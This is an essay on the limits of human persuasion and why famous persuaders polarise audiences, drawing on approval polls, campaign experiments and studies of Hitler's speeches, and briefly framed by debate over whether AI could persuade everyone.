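# The limits of human persuasion and why great persuaders often polarise their audiences

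## What it means to persuade an audience and to polarise it

Persuasion means using messages to change other people's attitudes or behaviour. Politicians, preachers, advertisers and charities practise it, and psychologists, economists, political scientists and philosophers study it. A few people have become famous for it, yet many of them were also among the most disliked people in their countries.

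Donald Trump is a clear modern case. In his first term as US president, an average of 88% of Republicans approved of him, according to Gallup's *Last Trump Job Approval 34%; Average Is Record-Low 41%*. That tied with Dwight Eisenhower's average as the highest from a president's own party in Gallup's records. Trump's 7% average among Democrats was the lowest from an opposing party in those records. Ronald Reagan, whose admirers called him the Great Communicator, averaged 83% among Republicans and 31% among Democrats. Trump's ratings have since fallen, but the split remains. The Straits Times' *Trump approval holds near career low at 32%, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2026) puts his approval among all Americans at 32% in mid-November, when 75% of Republicans still liked him.

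Some writers infer from records like these that no artificial intelligence could win over everyone. In an exchange that appears in *AI 92 behind the curve* (Mowshowitz, 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist compared a future AI with history's cult leaders and doubted that it could "convince us all to become its devotees". According to *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), AI systems already out-persuade expert humans in text conversations, so the doubt is about how much further they could go. It can rest on a skill ceiling, beyond which more ability brings no better results, or on an audience limit, which listeners' beliefs, loyalties and attention set whatever the speaker's skill. Approval ratings cannot establish either limit, because they do not measure how far a speaker has persuaded or polarised people.

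### Where persuasion ends

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) works with a definition of persuasion from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe and examines each part of it. On this definition, a persuader intends to influence someone's mental state, succeeds in doing so through communication, and leaves that person some freedom to refuse. The change must also go the way the persuader wanted. A speaker who changes minds by accident has not persuaded anyone, and neither has one whose speech drives listeners in the opposite direction.

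Economists tend to look at what people do. In *Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) survey field evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors. They define a persuasive communication as a message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. This includes messages that merely appeal as well as those that inform, but excludes payment and coercion. The two definitions overlap enough to use together, though each has trouble with borderline cases.

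Mobilising supporters is closely related to persuasion. In a study from 1926, Harold Gosnell gave 3,000 people a card reminding them to register to vote and gave 2,700 others nothing. Of those who received the card, 42% registered, compared with 33% of the others. DellaVigna and Gentzkow treat this as persuasion because behaviour changed, though nobody may have changed their opinion of any party or candidate. Similarly, a rally that sends a politician's existing admirers to the polls may win him an election without changing anyone's mind. Claims about persuasion should therefore specify the outcome. Gosnell's card affected registration, but his figures don't measure opinion.

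Payment is harder to separate from persuasion when the message contains the offer. A South African lender posted loan offers to its customers and randomly varied both the interest rate and details such as the picture on the letter. The choice of picture had a large effect on how many people borrowed, even though it didn't change the price of the loan. Researchers could distinguish the effect of the picture from that of the rate only because the lender had varied them separately. When a candidate promises a tax cut, nobody tests the same speech without the promise. The size of the response doesn't show whether payment or persuasion caused it, either. In one study of supermarket purchases, an extra television commercial each week had as much effect on inexperienced households' buying as a 10-cent price cut.

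A threat can be hard to tell from a warning. A factory owner might tell his staff that the plant will close if they vote to join a union. He has given them a reason if it would close because customers would leave, but he has coerced them if he would close it himself to punish them. The difference is who controls the outcome, which the staff may have no way of finding out.

Persuasion is hardest to distinguish from deception, because a speaker can deceive with true statements. McKenna describes a historian who defends a favourite figure by citing only the facts that flatter him. The historian offers evidence and the reader responds to it, so this may qualify as rational persuasion, but McKenna still calls it manipulative and perhaps deceptive. A slanted claim and a fair one can shift a survey answer by the same amount, so published effects may include some influence that a philosopher would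 refuse to call persuasion.

People who argue about AI often talk past each other about what counts as persuasion. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, includes the complaint that "superhuman persuasion" means different things to different people. Some include blackmail, bribery and lies, while others mean only ordinary talk, so we can learn little about blackmail from evidence that talk has limits.

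### How to measure an effect

A persuasive effect is the change in attitude or behaviour that a message causes, measured against people who did not receive it. Suppose support for a policy rises from 40% to 44% among listeners in the week after a speech. If support also rose from 40% to 43% among similar people who missed the speech, the speech accounts for only one of the four percentage points.

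*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) formally states why the comparison has to be between groups. A message's effect on a person is the difference between the attitude he would express after receiving it and the attitude he would express without it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers assign the message at random and compare the average attitudes of those who received it and those who did not. The same comparison within one part of the audience, such as the supporters of one party, gives a subgroup effect.

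Exposure means that a person receives a message and attends to it, which sending the message does not guarantee. In an advertising experiment with more than 1.5 million Yahoo users, only 64% of the people assigned to see a retailer's advertisements were shown any. An average over everyone in the assigned group therefore mixes people whom the advertisements failed to persuade with people who were never shown them.

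DellaVigna and Gentzkow correct for this with the persuasion rate, the share of exposed people, not already convinced, who change their behaviour. The reasoning behind it is short. Let y_0 be the share of people who would act without any message, e the share who receive it, and f the fraction of exposed, unconvinced people whom it converts. The share who act is then y_0 + e × f × (1 − y_0). Write that expression once for a treatment group T and once for a control group C, subtract, and solve for f. Multiplying by 100 gives a percentage:

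f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

In one worked example, a campaign posts letters urging people to vote, and turnout in the treatment group rises by 1 percentage point. Only 10% of that group received a letter, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, leaving 20% who could be persuaded. The persuasion rate is therefore 100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

So the letters converted half of the people they could have converted. They also raised turnout by 10 percentage points among those who received one, and by 1 point in the whole population. The last figure is the campaign's reach, the share of a whole population that a persuader moves, which depends on how many people are exposed as well as on the effect among them. All three numbers are correct, but a headline that the letters had "persuaded 50%" would mislead nearly everyone who read it.

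The figures differ in the same way in real campaigns. Canvassers in New Haven in 1998 raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%. That gain was modest, but they had contacted only 27% of the households on their list, and the persuasion rate was about 16%.

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a technical paper on how to interpret the measure, finds that the usual calculation often overstates the true rate. A bigger problem for famous speakers is that the formula has a term for people whom a message wins over but none for people it drives away. Anyone who would have acted but refuses after hearing the message lowers y_T and is not counted separately. This probably matters little for a reminder to vote, but when a third of the country detests the speaker, such refusals could account for most of the message's effect.

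### Three things that people call polarising

The word "polarisation" is even looser than "persuasion". *Understanding Polarization* (Singer, Bramson and Grim, 2017) distinguishes nine phenomena that go by the name, most of which are not needed to discuss speakers and audiences. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) defines polarisation as a property of relations between groups, so one person with extreme opinions does not amount to polarisation. DiMaggio and colleagues, quoted in Encyclopedia.pub's *Polarization (Politics)*, call it "both a state and a process", so a country can be divided without becoming more divided.

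People who call a politician polarising may mean any of three things. He may have a divided rating, meaning that one group likes him and another dislikes him at a given moment, whatever the cause. He may have a polarising effect, meaning that he or his message widens the gap between groups. Or he may provoke backlash, meaning that a group moves away from what the message recommends. Each can occur without the others, as three invented speeches show. The figures are the percentage of each of two groups that approves of the speaker before and after he asks for their support.

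| Invented speech | Group A | Group B | Divided rating? | Gap widens? | Backlash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous politician changes nobody's mind | 85 → 85 | 10 → 10 | Yes | No | No |
| A newcomer pleases both groups, one more than the other | 50 → 56 | 50 → 52 | No | Yes | No |
| A newcomer annoys both groups equally | 50 → 46 | 50 → 46 | No | No | Yes |

Presidential approval ratings show similar combinations, but wars and the economy move them as well as speeches, so they illustrate the arithmetic without isolating any speaker's effect. Pew Research Center's *Partisan gap in presidential approval is wider now than in past decades* gives yearly averages for Reagan, whose approval rose between his third and fourth years in office from 79.1% to 89.1% among Republicans and from 24.2% to 28.9% among Democrats. The gap between the parties grew from 54.9 points to 60.2 because his approval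 rose more among Republicans.

In George W. Bush's second term, by contrast, the partisan gap in his approval narrowed by almost 13 points because he lost more support among Republicans than among Democrats. His approval fell from 82.2% in his fifth year to 63.4% in his eighth among Republicans, and from 13.8% to 7.9% among Democrats. The parties were still deeply divided over him in his eighth year, with a gap of 55.5 points.

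A divided approval rating is not necessarily a sign of rhetorical power. In the same averages, 87% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approved of Joe Biden in his first year, a gap of 77 points, though few people would call him a spellbinding orator. Trump's gap in 2026 is 76 points.

Backlash is a stricter test than the other two because it compares what people think after hearing a message with what they would have thought had they never heard it. A Democrat who disliked Trump before a speech and dislikes him just as much afterwards has not moved. Guess and Coppock point out that if a subgroup's average shifts against the message, at least some of its members must have moved away from it, but when the average shifts towards the message, a few may still have moved away, hidden by the larger number who moved towards it. A wider spread of opinion does not by itself prove backlash, because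 opinions also spread out when everyone moves in the same direction and some move further. Guess and Coppock looked for backlash in three experiments and found none. Coppock (2019) goes further in *Persuasion in Parallel*, arguing that everyone responds to persuasive information in the same direction and by about the same amount.

### Adding up the groups

What a speaker gains overall depends on the size of each group as well as on how far it moves. Take an invented public in which 35% lean towards a speaker, 30% have no strong view and 35% lean against him. On a scale of 0 to 100, their average support for his policy stands at 70, 50 and 30. He gives a rousing speech. His supporters move up by 8 points, the middle group stays where it was, and his opponents drop by 10. To find the change in the whole public, multiply each group's share by its shift and add the results:

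(0.35 × 8) + (0.30 × 0) + (0.35 × −10) = 2.8 + 0 − 3.5 = −0.7

Average support has fallen from 50 to 49.3, while the gap between the outer groups has widened from 40 points to 58. A duller message that moved every group up by 2 points would raise the average to 52 and leave the gap at 40.

The duller message does more for the policy, but the rousing speech is more likely to make the speaker's reputation, because its large rise of 8 points happens among the people who come to the rallies and talk about them afterwards. If support among opponents had fallen by 8 points, the average would not have changed, and a poll reporting only the national figure would have shown no effect.

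The same speech, delivered with the same skill, can produce a net gain instead of a loss if fewer opponents hear it. Suppose half of the opponents never hear the speech, and the half who do still drop by 10 points, so that opponents as a group fall by 5. The sum becomes 2.8 − 1.75, a net gain of 1.05 points, and the gap widens by 13 points instead of 18.

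## How far leaders and campaigns have moved the public

American presidents are probably the best-documented political persuaders, because pollsters have followed them since the 1930s. In *On Deaf Ears*, the political scientist George Edwards (2003) used hundreds of polls from recent presidencies to check whether support for a policy rose after a president campaigned for it. It usually did not, even when the president was famous for his speeches. Experiments on election campaigns have since found effects that are small or close to zero. Yet a few leaders have won the approval of almost their whole country, so any limit on a leader's support is not always near half the public.

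### Presidents who asked for support

Edwards looked hardest at Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton. Both were known as good communicators and won re-election easily, as Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Clinton and Health Care* (2012) notes in summarising his book. If any president could move the public, they should have been able to.

Reagan spent years asking Americans to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, but aid to them became less popular as he spoke about it more. His general popularity did not help him on this issue. *But What Do the Polls Show?* (Kohut, 2009) reports that in the summer of 1986, 63% of Americans approved of his overall performance but only 34% approved of his handling of Nicaragua. Reagan complained in his memoirs that large numbers of people cared little about Central America and that many did not know where Nicaragua was.

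Clinton's 1993 campaign for health care reform is a better test of technique, since his White House planned it around public persuasion. Officials wrote the plan themselves, tested ways of describing it and took it to the public to put pressure on Congress. Polls found lukewarm support at first and strong rejection six months later, after people had heard more of the details. The administration blamed its own communication, but Edwards's wider record suggests otherwise, because presidents with very different gifts fared much the same.

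George W. Bush toured the country in 2005 to promote private accounts within Social Security, the public pension system. Support for the accounts fell from 58% in September 2004 to 54% in December and 46% in March 2005. As support fell between December and March, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about the plan rose from 23% to 43%.

Franklin Roosevelt's radio talks have perhaps the highest reputation of all. Edwards (2021), in *The Potential for Presidential Leadership*, points out that Roosevelt struggled to prepare the public for the Second World War and failed to win it over to his plan to add judges to the Supreme Court. Baum and Kernell (2001), in *Economic Class and Popular Support for Franklin Roosevelt in War and Peace*, compare the broadcasts with his approval in Gallup polls from 1937 to 1943, controlling for unemployment and the progress of the war. Each extra peacetime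 address in a month was associated with a rise in approval of about a tenth of a percentage point, with no reliable change among the poorest Americans. Four addresses, the most he gave in any month, were associated with a rise of half a point at most.

Trump came to office with more experience of self-promotion than any earlier president. Edwards assessed Trump's first term in Smerconish's *Was Donald Trump a Great Persuader While in Office?* and found the same pattern. The public opposed every health care reform Trump supported, while the Affordable Care Act, which he wanted to replace, became more popular than ever. His tax cuts, which should have been easy to sell, never won the support of even a plurality. He also held rallies in states such as West Virginia and Montana, where he was popular and a Democratic senator might be open to pressure, but the senators typically still opposed him.

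Edwards argues that opinion usually moves away from a president's position. Reagan, for example, wanted more defence spending, but fewer Americans wanted it at the end of his presidency than at the start. That shift may reflect the change in policy rather than a backlash against his speeches. On Edwards's account, a moderate public tends to get more liberal policy than it wants from Democrats and more conservative policy than it wants from Republicans. Someone who wanted a modest increase in the defence budget in 1981, and then saw a large one, could tell a pollster in 1985 that spending was high enough without having changed her mind about the right amount.

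The polls also have a weakness that favours Edwards's conclusion. A comparison of opinion before and after a speech has no control group, so it can't distinguish a speech that failed from one that stopped support from falling further. Pew Research Center found that pollsters had seldom asked the same question in the same way before and after presidents' appeals, but it still found enough cases to conclude that the speeches did little.

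Small effects are especially easy to miss. If a fifth of adults watched a speech and it converted one in twenty of them, national support would rise by one point. A typical survey, such as the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,521 adults in The Straits Times, has a margin of error of about three points. Edwards's evidence is therefore strong against the idea that great speakers produce large and lasting shifts, but much weaker against small ones.

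### What presidents gain by speaking

Presidents may have reason to appeal to the public even if they rarely change its opinion, because a speech can change what Congress does without changing what the public thinks. The Monkey Cage's *What Can Presidential Speeches Do?* (2011) describes a study by the political scientist Brandice Canes-Wrone, who examined televised prime-time addresses from 1957 to 2000, excluding the State of the Union. She found 99 domestic appeals for which a relevant poll existed. Presidents mostly chose to speak about policies that people already liked, which had 56% public support on average.

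Canes-Wrone compared 1,225 presidential budget proposals with what Congress enacted. Presidents had made public appeals for 79 of them. For domestic items, the final budget was 11 to 16 percentage points closer to the president's request when he had made an appeal. For foreign items, the difference was only about 2 points. Her statistical model allows for the possibility that presidents speak up when Congress already agrees with them, but effort is harder to allow for. The political scientist Andy Rudalevige objected in a comment on the article that a president who cares enough about an item to give a speech on it will probably also bargain harder for it in private.

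Her explanation is that an appeal makes a popular issue more prominent, so members of Congress find it riskier to resist. This is agenda-setting, which requires drawing the public's attention to an issue but not changing its opinion. Edwards doubts that presidents can do even this reliably, because they pursue many policies at once and compete with other voices for airtime. Bush's Social Security campaign did put the issue on the agenda, but the extra attention seems to have hurt him. Publicity helps a president whose policy people already like, which is consistent with Edwards's view that successful presidents exploit opportunities instead of creating them. Reagan's celebrated victory on taxes and spending in 1981 came after a landslide and during an economic crisis, when many members of Congress had lost faith in the older remedies.

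A speech may also strengthen the support a president already has. Gallup twice interviewed people soon after a Roosevelt broadcast, once about government spending and once about helping Britain at the risk of war. Baum and Kernell divided the answers by whether people approved of Roosevelt and whether they had heard the broadcast. The figures are the percentages who supported his position.

| Roosevelt's position | View of Roosevelt | Heard the address | Did not hear it |
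|---|---|---|---|
| More government spending, 1938 | Approve | 78 | 66 |
| More government spending, 1938 | Disapprove | 14 | 16 |
| Help Britain despite the risk of war, 1941 | Approve | 77 | 63 |
| Help Britain despite the risk of war, 1941 | Disapprove | 31 | 32 |

Among Roosevelt's admirers, those who had listened to his broadcasts were 12 to 14 points more favourable than those who had not, while listeners and non-listeners among his detractors barely differed. If the broadcasts caused these differences, they widened the gap between admirers and detractors by about 15 points without any measurable backlash. But people chose whether to listen, and admirers who already agreed with Roosevelt may have been the most likely to tune in.

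Rottinghaus (2013), in *Going Partisan*, notes that modern presidents travel mostly to states they won, though a president trying to convert opponents ought to go elsewhere. He argues that they go to rally their own voters, whose enthusiasm then keeps the party's members of Congress in line. He finds that visits do raise support among the president's partisans, but only by about half a percentage point a year. Edwards thinks that Trump's rallies and tweets probably helped to keep Republicans on his side, and that this made it harder for Republicans in Congress to oppose him. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst found some experimental support for the idea that leaders have special influence over their own side. When the message was one that listeners didn't expect from them, Obama and Trump moved members of their own parties by more than the content of a speech could explain.

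Opinion polls may also miss some of a leader's influence. Pedemonte (2020), in *Fireside Chats*, studied a 1935 broadcast in which Roosevelt presented new social policies. Radio exposure varied between cities, which allowed a comparison that national polls do not. Spending on durable goods rose in cities with more exposure. The likely reason is that listeners came to expect a more secure future. A president can create that expectation by announcing a policy, without persuading people to support it.

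### Experiments on campaigns

Elections allow a cleaner test, because a campaign can choose at random which voters to contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) draws on 49 field experiments. Forty were existing studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and nine were new tests of door-to-door canvassing by Working America, a labour organisation, in 2015 and 2016. The paper's best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

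That finding answers an old objection to studies of campaigns, that each side may persuade many people but the two efforts cancel out. In these experiments the opposing campaign did not know who had received a visit, so it could not direct its reply at those people alone. If the visits had worked, the people who received them would have voted differently from the people who did not.

Campaign contact many months before an election often changed people's stated choice when researchers measured it immediately, but the change faded before election day. The same methods usually had no effect when campaigns used them in the final weeks. Kalla and Broockman suggest that by then voters have heard most of the information they care to retain, and that they can learn most of what they want to know from the party label. Campaigns did persuade voters in primaries, where all the candidates belong to one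 party, and on ballot measures, where no party label appears beside the choice. The same voters may therefore be easier to persuade in a spring primary than in a November general election.

Campaigns can also find exceptions through experiments. Working America ran them early to learn which voters responded, then concentrated on similar people. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this produced an extra 5.6 votes for every 100 conversations, compared with targeting by polls, experience and intuition. That would matter in a close race. But this approach worked only in some elections, and it requires enough money to run large experiments first.

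Advertising has produced similar results under more favourable conditions. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*, ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, with about 34,000 participants and 49 real advertisements. Some participants watched a political advertisement and others watched a commercial for something else. The political advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The change in voting intentions, 0.7 percentage points, was too small to distinguish from no effect. Participants had just watched the advertisement, so these figures don't reflect the difficulty of reaching voters in a real campaign. The effects were about the same for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attacks and positive messages, so the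 small average is unlikely to hide a large gain on one side and a large loss on the other.

Later work found more variation. Hewitt, Broockman, Coppock and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed more than 600 advertisements that campaigns had tested during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The average effects were again small, but some advertisements worked noticeably better than others, and a campaign that tested several before choosing could get more votes for its money. In experiments on the 2020 election, Broockman and Kalla found that information about Joe Biden changed more minds than information about Trump, probably because people knew less about Biden. Even a skilled persuader may therefore struggle to change minds about a very famous politician.

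One study did find signs of opposite movements behind an average near zero. Aggarwal, Allen, Coppock and colleagues (2023) studied an online advertising campaign against Trump that covered about two million voters in five closely contested states. The campaign had no clear effect on overall turnout, but turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. Both changes are small, and the fall could be due to chance, but the difference between the groups probably is not. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that research on digital campaigns has too often looked only at the average effect, when the campaigns aim at particular groups.

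These experiments measure the effect of one more visit or advertisement on top of everything voters have already seen, not the effect of a politician's whole career. Kalla and Broockman say their evidence does not cover a candidate's positions, qualities or overall message. A leader who persuades his party to adopt a new position on trade may change millions of votes, but an experiment that randomises leaflets would not measure that effect.

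### Public figures with divided ratings

Trump's ratings in late 2026 are low and sharply divided. In November, 31% of Americans approved of his performance and 66% disapproved (Strength In Numbers, 2026). Among people who had voted for him in 2024, 71% still approved, down from 84% in May 2025. In Pew Research Center's surveys, which count people who lean towards a party as members of it, his approval fell from 84% to 69% among Republicans between February 2025 and July 2026, and from 10% to 6% among Democrats. Most of his recent losses have therefore come from his own side, during a war with Iran that has pushed up fuel prices. Only 19% of Americans approved of his handling of prices in November. The cost of living seems to have weakened his supporters' loyalty, and there is no sign that his speaking has changed.

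Barack Obama, a very different speaker, also divided the parties. In Gallup's averages for his two terms, about 83% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans approved of him. The gap has been growing under presidents of every style, so it isn't good evidence that his speeches drove Republicans away. In Dwight Eisenhower's first year, 56% of Democrats approved of the Republican president. Pew finds that the gap has widened since then mainly because presidents now get less approval from the other party. Obama inherited most of that division when he took office in 2009.

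Margaret Thatcher won three British general elections in a row, but the Conservatives never took more than 44% of the vote under her leadership. When she died in 2013, an ICM poll for the Guardian found that 50% of people thought she had been good for Britain and 34% thought she had been bad. She had left office 23 years earlier, so people were judging policies such as the closure of coal mines and the sale of council houses at least as much as anything she had said.

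Martin Luther King held no office, and people now remember him as one of the great American orators. In 1966 Gallup found that about a third of Americans viewed him favourably and 63% unfavourably. By 2011, the favourable share was 94%. King died in 1968, so he can't have persuaded the public himself in the decades between. Over that time laws changed, many of his opponents died, and schools taught children to admire him. His low rating in 1966 doesn't show that he was failing to persuade people. Americans were deeply divided over civil rights, so a man who demanded change would have had many enemies however well he spoke. Some people may also have accepted some of his demands while disliking him.

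A poll can also record a large change in approval when the leader has persuaded nobody. Clinton's approval rose from 61% to 71% in two weeks in January 1998, after news broke of his affair with Monica Lewinsky, a White House intern. Kohut attributes the rise to anger at the way the news media had prejudged him. If Clinton had given an unusually good speech that fortnight, commentators would probably have given it the credit. A divided rating at a single moment says even less about whether the speaker caused the division. (Hitler rose before reliable opinion polls existed, so his case needs other kinds of evidence altogether.)

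Gillingham, Kotchen, Levinsohn and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, studied how Tesla's sales changed after its chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter in October 2022 and became an open supporter of Republican causes. They used monthly vehicle registrations to compare changes in American counties with more Democratic voters and counties with more Republican voters. They estimate that without Musk's politics, Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025, or 1 million to 1.26 million more vehicles. Other companies' electric and hybrid sales rose by 17% to 22% as buyers went elsewhere.

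The county comparison improves on a poll because it removes changes that affected the whole country, such as interest rates. It still assumes that nothing else affected sales differently in Democratic and Republican counties at the same time. A new rival that sold well in liberal cities would make Musk's effect look larger than it was. If the estimate is roughly right, Musk offended the people most likely to buy from him, since electric cars had sold best among Democrats, and admiration from Republicans could not make up for the lost sales. The study does not show that he failed as a political persuader, because he may have gained influence with one group while losing customers in another.

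### Leaders whom almost everyone approved of

Prominent leaders do not always divide the public. Pew recorded George W. Bush's approval at 51% at the start of September 2001 and 86% on 20 September, after the attacks of 11 September. Political scientists call such a jump a rally effect: people support their leader when they feel that the country is under threat. Bush spoke well in those weeks, but no president in Edwards's study gained anything like 35 points from a speech in ordinary times. Bush's approval fell to 65% by July 2002 and 36% by July 2006.

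Edwards found only two cases in which support for a president's policy rose after he spoke for it, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money. They were Reagan's bombing of Libya and the Gulf War under George H. W. Bush, whom few people considered a great communicator. Both involved military force, which suggests that support rose mainly because the public rallied behind the president during a conflict, rather than because of what he said.

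Kohut gives the elder Bush more credit. Americans were unsure about fighting Iraq in August 1990, and Bush set out to change their minds. He obtained a United Nations deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, then asked Congress to authorize force. As Congress debated in January 1991, the share of Americans who wanted to use force immediately or within a month rose from 48% to 58% in about a week. Bush's leadership probably did help to move opinion, but he led largely by getting others to endorse the war, so it's hard to know how much his own arguments contributed. His approval reached a record high that March, but he lost the presidential election the following year.

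Roosevelt's wartime ratings may help explain why opponents join a rally. Before the war, 73% of Americans on government relief approved of him, against 34% of the richest group, a gap of 39 points. The gap shrank to 22 points in 1940 and 1941 and to 11 in 1942 and 1943, mostly because better-off people began to approve of him. Baum and Kernell suggest that Republican leaders criticised him less after he won them over to his foreign policy. If so, that drop in criticism from their own side may be why richer voters moved towards him. They also find that the war itself boosted his approval only briefly, and that rising casualties were lowering it within five months of Pearl Harbor.

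Nayib Bukele of El Salvador has kept very high approval for much longer. He won re-election in February 2024 with about 85% of the vote, and polls around that time often put his approval near 90%. He uses social media skilfully, but he also had results to point to. The official murder rate fell from more than 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 2.4 in 2023. Much of the fall came before his government declared a state of emergency in March 2022 and began jailing suspected gang members, more than 80,000 of them since then. Salvadorans who had paid extortion money for years could see the difference in their own streets. The two parties that had governed before him had lost most of their credibility, and his nearest rival took about 6% of the vote.

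Some Salvadorans may have been afraid to criticise him to a pollster, given how easily the police could arrest people. The election is a partial check on this. The ballot was secret and the result was close to the polls, but about half of registered voters did not vote and the opposition had few means of competing with the government. Fear could explain some of his rating, but probably not most of it.

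*Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach, Marquardt and colleagues, 2017) measured this kind of caution more directly in Russia. Respondents saw a list of politicians and said only how many they supported. For a random half of them, the list also included Vladimir Putin. Nobody had to reveal a view of him, but the difference between the two groups' average answers gives the share who supported him. If the averages were 1.1 for the shorter list and 1.9 for the longer one, Putin's support would be 80%. The actual estimates in early 2015 were about 80%, within ten points of what people said when asked outright. So the approval was mostly sincere, though sincere approval can still depend on what people have been allowed to hear. Russia had annexed Crimea a year earlier, and state television dominated the news.

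Narendra Modi governs a country with competitive elections and a strong opposition in many states, so his popularity is harder to explain by fear or the lack of an alternative. In a 2023 Pew survey, 79% of Indians had a favourable opinion of him. The following year, his party won about 37% of the national vote and lost its majority in parliament. Evidently, millions of people liked Modi but voted for other parties. Some of those parties were his allies, and Indians vote for local candidates as well as for a prime minister.

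## What Hitler's speeches and Nazi radio did to German opinion

Studies of Hitler's speeches and Nazi radio mostly find effects of a few percentage points or less, in years when the Nazi vote rose by more than thirty points. There are no reliable polls from those years, so researchers compare election returns from places that heard Nazi propaganda with returns from places that did not. Their findings give little support to the common claim that Hitler proves a great speaker can win over a whole country.

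### How Hitler took power without a majority

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Nazi Party won 2.6% of the vote in the parliamentary election of 1928, 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. The July 1932 result was its best in a free election, but more than 60% of voters still chose other parties. In November 1932 its share fell to 33.1%. Hitler also ran for president in spring 1932 and lost the second round to the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, by 36.7% to 53%.

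Hitler expected to become chancellor after the July election, but Hindenburg refused to appoint him. The Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, so the democratic parties could not form a majority, and governments had been ruling by presidential decree since 1930. Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025), in *Going Viral*, a study of Nazi marches, note that by December many observers thought the Nazis would never come to power. Then conservative politicians, among them the former chancellor Franz von Papen, persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler in a deal they hoped would keep the Nazis under control. He took office on 30 January 1933, less than three months after two thirds of voters had chosen other parties. Minority support was enough because he then needed only the backing of a few men around the president.

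The new government quickly took control of the police and the radio. After a fire at the parliament building in February, a decree suspended most civil liberties, and the police arrested Communist leaders. In the election of 5 March the Nazis won 43.9% of the vote, still not a majority. Their gain of almost 11 points since November therefore reflects force as well as any persuasion. The nationalist DNVP and the Catholic Centre Party then helped them pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. By the summer every other party was illegal.

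### The places where Hitler spoke

The German authorities believed Hitler's speeches were persuasive. In 1925 Bavaria banned him from speaking in public, and many other states followed. His party did badly while the bans were in force and soared after they ended, one reason historians have given his speeches so much credit. But Prussia lifted its ban in November 1928, and the Great Depression began a year later, so the Depression could also explain the party's rise.

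Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tried to separate the two. They traced 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million, counting people each time they came. Audiences ranged from 400 people in a small-town gym to perhaps 100,000 at a Hamburg sports field.

Hitler chose where to speak, so the places he visited differed from the others before he spoke. He favoured counties with many voters and, after he began campaigning by aeroplane in April 1932, counties near an airfield. Selb and Munzert used these and other factors, including speeches by his propaganda chief Joseph Goebbels, to estimate how likely Hitler was to visit each county. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about as likely to be visited. They treated a county as visited if its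 centre was within ten kilometres of a speech. They left out counties whose centres were ten to twenty kilometres away, because people there might have travelled to hear him.

The estimate is a difference between two differences:

effect = (vote after − vote before) in visited places − (vote after − vote before) in unvisited places

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both kinds of place equally, such as a national rise in unemployment. The table gives the results for the paired counties, calculated from the estimates in Selb and Munzert's appendix. Each figure is the change in the percentage of all eligible voters who voted for the Nazis, or for Hitler in the presidential race. Changes are measured from the previous election, or from the first round for the runoff.

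| Election | Unvisited places | Visited places | Effect of a visit | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | +12.7 | +13.1 | +0.4 | ±2.4 |
| Presidential runoff, April 1932 | +4.0 | +5.2 | +1.2 | ±1.0 |
| July 1932 | +19.3 | +17.0 | −2.3 | ±1.8 |
| November 1932 | −4.9 | −4.7 | +0.2 | ±0.8 |
| March 1933 | +11.1 | +11.6 | +0.5 | ±1.4 |

The Nazi vote rose by 19 points before July 1932 in places that Hitler had not visited, and by slightly less in places that he had. The gap is probably not a backlash against his speeches, because he tended to speak in cities, where the party was gaining less anyway. Without pairing visited places with unvisited ones, the gap is larger, at 3.8 points, and the pairing may not have removed all of the difference between cities and other places. Either way, the party's largest gain did not depend on Hitler appearing in person.

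The 1932 runoff was the exception. Hindenburg restricted the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances, as many as five in a day. The Hertie School press release *Hitler's campaign appearances had little effect on election results* puts his gain near those appearances at one to two percentage points. If a fifth of the electorate lived near enough to be affected, a gain of 1.2 points there would have added about a quarter of a point to his national vote, and he lost by 16 points. This is a small effect, given that an intense, unanswered campaign is about as favourable as conditions get for a speaker.

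The estimate for September 1930, the election in which the Nazis broke through, is less certain than the others. Its margin of error allows for a gain of more than two points. Town-level data, which exist for that election but not for those of 1932, suggest a gain of 2.4 points within five kilometres of a speech, though this could be due to chance. Turnout near Hitler's appearances was also about 2.4 points lower than it would otherwise have been, which seems to have hurt the Communists most. Nazi events often came with organised violence against opponents, so some Communist voters may have stayed at home out of fear.

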